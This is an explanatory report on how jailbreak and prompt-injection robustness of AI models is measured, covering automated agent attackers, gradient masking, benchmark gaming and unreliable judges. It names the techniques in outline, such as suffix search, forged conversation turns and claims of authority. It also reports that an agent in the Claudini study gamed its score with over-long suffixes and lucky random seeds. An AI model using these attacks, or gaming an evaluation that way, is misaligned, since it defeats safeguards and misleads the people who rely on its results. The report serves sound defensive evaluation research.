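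Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI then blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Testing after the launch, FAR.AI found none for under $14,000. OpenAI's fixes may explain some of the difference, and the institute may have had better access or more skilled attackers. A buyer who saw only FAR.AI's result would probably trust the model too much.

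### AI agents as attackers

A good adaptive attack takes expert work, which is one reason many researchers test their defences poorly. AI agents could do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers. Each agent received a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change each image. The agent had to write a program that altered the images to fool the classifier, and it succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original value.

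The benchmark has 51 real defences, in the often messy code that researchers released, and 24 exercises, which implement published defences in clean code for students. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences and the best on the exercises broke 75%, but these were different models. Carlini and colleagues added stronger results when they published the benchmark in July:

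| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Programming was the main obstacle. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. It made a single-step attack work on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. None of the agents in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated TensorFlow release, because they kept calling functions that the release did not have. An agent's failure was therefore weak evidence that a defence was robust. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and newer models would probably do better.

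#### Agents that improve the attack itself

*Claudini* (2026) used agents to invent better attack algorithms. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published attack algorithms for language models and their results. It wrote a new algorithm, tested it, studied the result and repeated this about 100 times without human help. The algorithms had the simple goal of finding a suffix that makes a model output a random sequence of tokens.

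The researchers then tested the best algorithm against MetaSecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore prompt injections. The algorithm had to make the model print "Hacked" instead of answering the user. It succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after a separate program had tuned the earlier methods' settings. The agent had never worked on MetaSecAlign or on prompt injection, so it had not simply exploited a quirk of the test.

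The agent depended heavily on earlier human work. Starting with all 33 methods, it reduced the loss on one model to 0.12. When it started with only one of them, the widely used gradient attack GCG, it reduced the loss only to 2.12, even though it could search the internet. Most of its progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. It added few new techniques, mainly ways to restart a stuck search.

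Agents can also cheat. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and started using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss during development but did not help on new cases. A tester who uses an agent needs to score its attacks on cases the agent has not seen and review what the agent did.

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least survive this kind of attack. This is a reasonable minimum for defences with open weights, since the method is automatic and beat every published attack it was compared with. But the method needs gradients, so outsiders cannot run it on a closed commercial model. Passing the test would also be little evidence of robustness to plain-language attacks, which people and language models find without gradients.

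#### Attacks on working agents

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied a similar process to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which they ran with three Chinese models. Their attacker doesn't need gradients. It proposes explanations for why an attack might work, tests them and keeps those that hold up repeatedly. One explanation it kept was that several edits can each look harmless but together remove a security check.

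With one attempt per new case and no feedback, these explanations led to successful attacks 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival automated method. The static attacks published with the three benchmarks averaged about 37% and did slightly better than the new method on one benchmark, though they had the advantage of being written for the specific cases. An automated attacker can still be weaker than a simple collection of known attacks, so testers should run both.

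The explanations also helped with defence. When Mao and colleagues changed the agents to remove the conditions the attacks relied on, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points.

### Matching the attacker to the claim

No single attacker suits every test. The table sets out reasonable choices for five common claims:

| Claim | Attackers | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| An update has not reopened old weaknesses | Saved attacks that once worked on the same system | Share that work again |
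| A new defence works | Its designers, automated search and an AI agent, all with full knowledge of the defence | ASR as the budget grows, until it levels off |
| One model is harder to attack than another | The same attackers for both, free to adapt to each | ASR at several budgets, broken down by task |
| Attacking a product does not pay | Outsiders with realistic limits on accounts and attempts | Money or time per success, using the cheapest attack found |
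| A product prevents catastrophic misuse | Paid experts with automated tools and full knowledge of the safeguards | Hours spent and every general method found |

Nasr and colleagues point out that the designers of a research defence are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. Designers should therefore spend time attacking their own defences by hand. They should also release them in a form that others can easily attack. A small team that can't afford a competition can still run an automated search and publish the curve of successes against attempts.

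A company that tests a deployed product can set more realistic limits. If it reliably suspends accounts after five suspicious requests and attackers cannot easily open new ones, a test with 200 attempts from one account exaggerates the risk. These limits should apply to tests of the whole product, with all its filters and monitoring. The company also needs to test the model without these protections, because an attacker may find a way around them.

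Such limits are harder to justify when one success could be catastrophic. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon may be willing to spend months, and needs only one method that works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system. This costs more than an ordinary test, but a company that tests only with uninformed outsiders will not know how well its defences work once the details leak.

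Estimates of how much effort an attack takes need regular updates. In February 2026, less than three months after Davies reported that experts needed hours to break some models, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company that relies on attacks taking a lot of effort should repeat its measurements when such a technique appears, even if its own product has not changed.

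## Why do gains on robustness benchmarks fail to hold?

Most gains that later disappeared came from tests that missed adversarial inputs a better attacker could find. Some attacks could not search properly, some were the same for every defence, and some large collections of attacks were mostly variations on a few tricks. Scoring errors also distort results, since a judge can count failed attacks as successes and a model that does less work can look more robust.

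### Attacks that could not optimise

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attack follows. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and kept to the threat model in each defence's own paper. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of them:

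| Defence | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generator | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its designers built an attack specifically for it and trained the model against that attack. The attack was weak, and the model learned to withstand only that attack. It ended up less robust than a model trained adversarially without the encoding, which kept about 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same effect in many defences that had been combined with adversarial training.

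In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different model cut the encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%, which was a warning sign of masking. The designers of random resizing considered a stronger attack that covered many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging gradients.

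The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Their claims were more modest than those of the other defences, and they held. The better one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, they reduced the accuracy of every one and found that most added no robustness. The researchers behind 12 of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply.

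Tramèr and colleagues picked these 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they reported every defence they picked, which means they did not leave out failed attacks. The result is strong evidence that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers is not enough. Designers hope the attack will fail, so they have less reason than outsiders to keep improving it.

### When every defence faces the same attack

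AutoAttack avoids some evaluation mistakes by running the same four attacks on every image classifier, which also makes the scores comparable. But a defense can then rank higher on the leaderboard by making those four attacks less effective.

MeanSparse is an operator that researchers add to a model after training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average. Suppose the average is 0.50 and the operator replaces every value within 0.05 of it. Moving a value from 0.48 to 0.53 then has no effect on later layers. Moving it to 0.56 does have an effect, but an attack that follows the true gradient can't detect this because the gradient at 0.48 is zero. As with rounding, the attacker can get around the zero gradient with BPDA.

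RobustBench lists two models with MeanSparse, and a third model with a different addition, a Stable Neural ODE block. The table compares each with the model it was built on:

| CIFAR-10 model | AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current leader | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Current leader with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 2023 model | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 2023 model with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
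| 2021 model | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| 2021 model with Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, the leading model withstood attacks on 157 more of the 10,000 test images with MeanSparse than without it. APGD with BPDA then broke enough additional images to leave the MeanSparse version 61 behind the original. The other two pairs follow the same pattern. For the Stable Neural ODE, the stronger attack simply ran APGD on the original 2021 model and tried the resulting images on the modified one.

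The better attacks removed the evidence that the additions had helped, but the additions did not necessarily make the models worse. Every figure in the table is an upper bound, and a new attack might lower the original models' scores too.

AutoAttack's fixed budget can also overstate robustness. The k-winners-take-all defence had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% once testers gave the Square Attack 30 starting points, so 60% of the images AutoAttack counted as robust were not. RobustBench also reports that an adaptive attack reduced a different model with the same defence to 0.16%.

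Benchmark gains can fail to hold even when nobody is gaming the leaderboard. If many researchers submit methods that add no real robustness, the ones that happen to make AutoAttack less effective will score highest. RobustBench corrects for this by ranking models on the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for each, but the correction works only when someone writes a better attack.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

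Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Developers instead run automated attackers against a model, keep the prompts that work, and use them to test or retrain it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on an experiment in which the larger collection of prompts produced the weaker defence.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two tools that train a language model to write prompt injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) presented RL-Hammer. The researchers used both tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained two copies of Qwen3-4B, each on one tool's successful attacks, and tested both with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

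| Measure | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| ASR of the best unseen attack after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The last row compares two retrained models, so it does not show that retraining made the model easier to hijack than before. The comparison is also based on only 19 and 11 successes in 40 tasks, and simple attacks had already broken all 40 on the unprotected model. The gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

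Their explanation is that an attacker that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, keeps using it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer learned to satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

This probably explains part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. By the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training. If both were narrow, narrowness alone doesn't explain why the model trained on PISmith's attacks did worse.

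A June paper from the same three institutions has more direct evidence. He and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on a narrow set of static attacks plus attacks from RL-Hammer, which had concentrated on two templates. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, an increase that the average alone would have hidden.

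They then ran RL-Hammer with and without an extra reward for new strategies. After each successful injection, a language model described the strategy behind it, and the attacker earned more if earlier strategies explained the new one poorly. The researchers divided each run into five phases and trained a fresh copy of the model on the attacks from each phase. Without the extra reward, the success rate of an unseen attack rose from 20% against the first copy to 25% against the last. With the extra reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. These opposite trends support the explanation, but the success rate with the extra reward started 30 points higher and ended only five points lower than the rate without it.

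#### Do attackers always narrow?

An attacker trained only to succeed has no reason to keep trying different things. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how quickly variety disappears when an attacker and a defender train against each other. For each harmful request, Tava converted eight attacks into embeddings and calculated how far apart they were:

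diversity retained = average distance between attacks after training ÷ average distance before training

After 24 updates to the attacker, diversity in the three runs had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times its starting value. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs diversity rose before it fell, in one case to 1.66 times its starting value, so a shorter experiment might have led to the opposite conclusion.

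*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found some contrary evidence. Among several trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more diverse successful attacks. However, an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Both studies measure diversity by the distance between embeddings, which a change of wording can increase even if the trick is the same.

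In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) instead count how many techniques an attacker succeeds with, from a list of 34 ways to construct an injection. They ran several attackers on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, a larger open model. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning broke the most scenarios, 84.1%, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Their own attacker, also called AutoPI, works through the whole list. It broke only 42.9% of the scenarios but succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for the trained attacker.

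AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because the same list is used to guide its attacks and to score them. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's still covered more techniques, with an average of 22.9 against 16.5, but the gap was smaller.

An attacker that leaves a model's weaknesses unexploited also makes a poor test. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker limited to forging a new turn in the conversation in only 36%. The general attacker had left much of that weakness unexploited.

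Gains measured on a narrow set of attacks can partly hold against others. *TRACER* (2026) describes training a model to resist instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Training cut the attack success rate from 65.5% to 6.1% on the original attack templates. The trained model's rate was 10.0% on new paraphrases and 23.8% on attacks aimed at the behaviour it had learned. The untrained model's rate on the attacks aimed at that behaviour was 70.0%, so the reduction was about three quarters as large as on the original templates.

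### Judges that flag harmless replies

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reported that these judges do little better than chance on the replies that matter most.

The study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and five attacks:

- repeating the plain request
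- GCG, a gradient attack that adds a suffix
- a version of GCG that also learns from a judge's scores
- Best-of-N, which tries many random variations
- PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt

A first judge, StrongREJECT, picked out the replies that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. By the study's counts, only 1,437 of the replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

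The researchers tested four more judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. The accuracy of the judge built for HarmBench was as low as 45% on one model's replies to plain requests, and 58% on another's. Changing the threshold did not help much. For one judge and one model, the chance that the judge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

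The study labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals that make up most replies to an attack. These figures therefore don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies, and the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. All four judges also date from 2024, and current models may judge better. But attack success rates depend on flagged replies, so errors among those replies can distort the rates substantially.

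They matter most for attacks with many attempts. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts in this study. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly record a success against a model that never gives a harmful reply:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

The study proposes a simple correction:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × share of flagged replies that are really harmful

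In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest corrected one. The correction can lower the rate too much if several replies to the same request are flagged. If 25% of flagged replies are really harmful, a single flagged reply means a 25% chance that the attack worked. With five, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 76%, assuming the errors are independent. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

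Requiring several judges to agree gives limited protection against errors, because judges can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When the other three judges had all misjudged a reply, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%. This calls for some caution about Franco's tests of Claude models, which counted a jailbreak only if four of five judges agreed, although those judges were different models from different companies.

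The judge that scores a test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could filter a model's replies with that same judge. The attack success rate would then be zero by construction, even if every reply that passed the filter was dangerous. A filter that only resembles the judge has some of the same advantage. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge, so a real success goes unrecorded.

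### When lost usefulness looks like robustness

An agent can follow fewer injections because it completes fewer tasks of any kind. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its users' tasks and follows 40% of injections. A developer then adds a filter that stops half of all runs at random. The attack success rate falls to 20%, which looks like a large improvement, but the filter cannot recognise an attack, and the share of users' tasks completed also falls, to 30%.

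The retraining experiment by He and colleagues may contain a milder version of this. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack also fell by a fifth, from 61.9% to 49.5%. If the model's success at injected tasks had also dropped by a fifth because it had become less capable, that alone would have lowered the attack success rate to about 26.6%, roughly half of the observed fall. This estimate is rough because injected tasks may be easier or harder than ordinary ones.

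Adding reasoning about the user's task to the training improved both measures. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and the model completed 54.6% of clean tasks. The paper on the November experiment reports that its own method, PIPETTE, avoided the loss in clean-task performance. PIPETTE rewards the attacker for new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks after this training, up from 61.86%. Adaptive attackers with around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

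Refusals distort jailbreak scores in the same way. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, Claude Fable 5 lost most of its lead under tree search.

### What static tests are still good for

Static tests take far less compute than adaptive attacks. Running AgentDojo's standard injection on every scenario takes 949 agent runs. The full version of AutoPI needed 305,400 runs and 96 hours of GPU time on the same benchmark, and it used the least compute per attempt of the adaptive attackers that Damianakis and Psounis compared. A developer who changes a model every few days can run the static test after each change, but probably not the adaptive one.

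A static test also makes it easier to tell why a score changed. If the inputs are the same as last time, the difference comes from the model or from random variation. With an adaptive attacker, it may also come from the attacker, which is why Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are hard to compare. If an old injection works again after an update, that failure alone shows the developer has a problem, whatever a better attacker might find.

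We can conclude much less from a low score on a static test. The standard injection broke fairly similar shares of scenarios on two models, 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. The best adaptive attacker broke 84.1% on Qwen but only six of 97 scenarios on Haiku, two more than the standard injection. This difference could not be seen in the static scores. Qwen3.6-35B also wrote AutoPI's injections, so a stronger language model might have done better against Haiku.

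Static tests also stop measuring progress once models pass them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations. A saturated test can still catch a regression, because a rise in the attack success rate from 0% to 3% after an update is worth investigating. It can't show that a new model is more robust than the last one, or that a developer has fixed a weakness the test never covered. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google still replay a fixed set of attacks from a public competition for their reports.

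### Are language models harder to evaluate than image classifiers?

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that progress would be even harder for language models than it had been for image models. With images, researchers could agree on what counts as success (a wrong label), what the attacker may do (change each pixel slightly) and how to search for the worst case (follow the gradient). With jailbreaks, there is no agreed definition of harm, no limit on the prompt and no reliable gradient. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for a classifier because anyone could retrain it to give wrong answers.

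Commercial models are also harder to study because companies update them without announcing it and surround them with filters that outsiders can't see. A researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system, and can't tell whether the defence has improved or the company has only blocked the published attack.

Part of this argument is now weaker. Rando and colleagues observed that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, but OpenAI's trained attacker has since broken far more scenarios than people did on at least one model. Success is also easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because AgentDojo can check an agent's actions without a judge.

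Rando and colleagues also raise some objections to their own view. First, the new problems are messier because they are real, whereas few attackers ever needed to change pixels by 8/255. Second, stopping jailbreaks may be simpler in principle, since a model only has to avoid certain behaviour, while a classifier must classify every picture correctly. Third, combining imperfect defences may make attacks rare enough in practice.

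They recommend that researchers state whether a paper aims to expose a danger in a deployed product or to learn how robustness works. The first aim does not require a precise definition of harm if the danger is plain. The second is better served by a narrow problem with an exact measure of success. However, an exact measure does not guarantee a sound test. Most of the defences that failed in 2018 and 2020 were for image classifiers, where anyone could check whether a label was wrong, but their designers still overestimated them by testing with attacks that were too weak.
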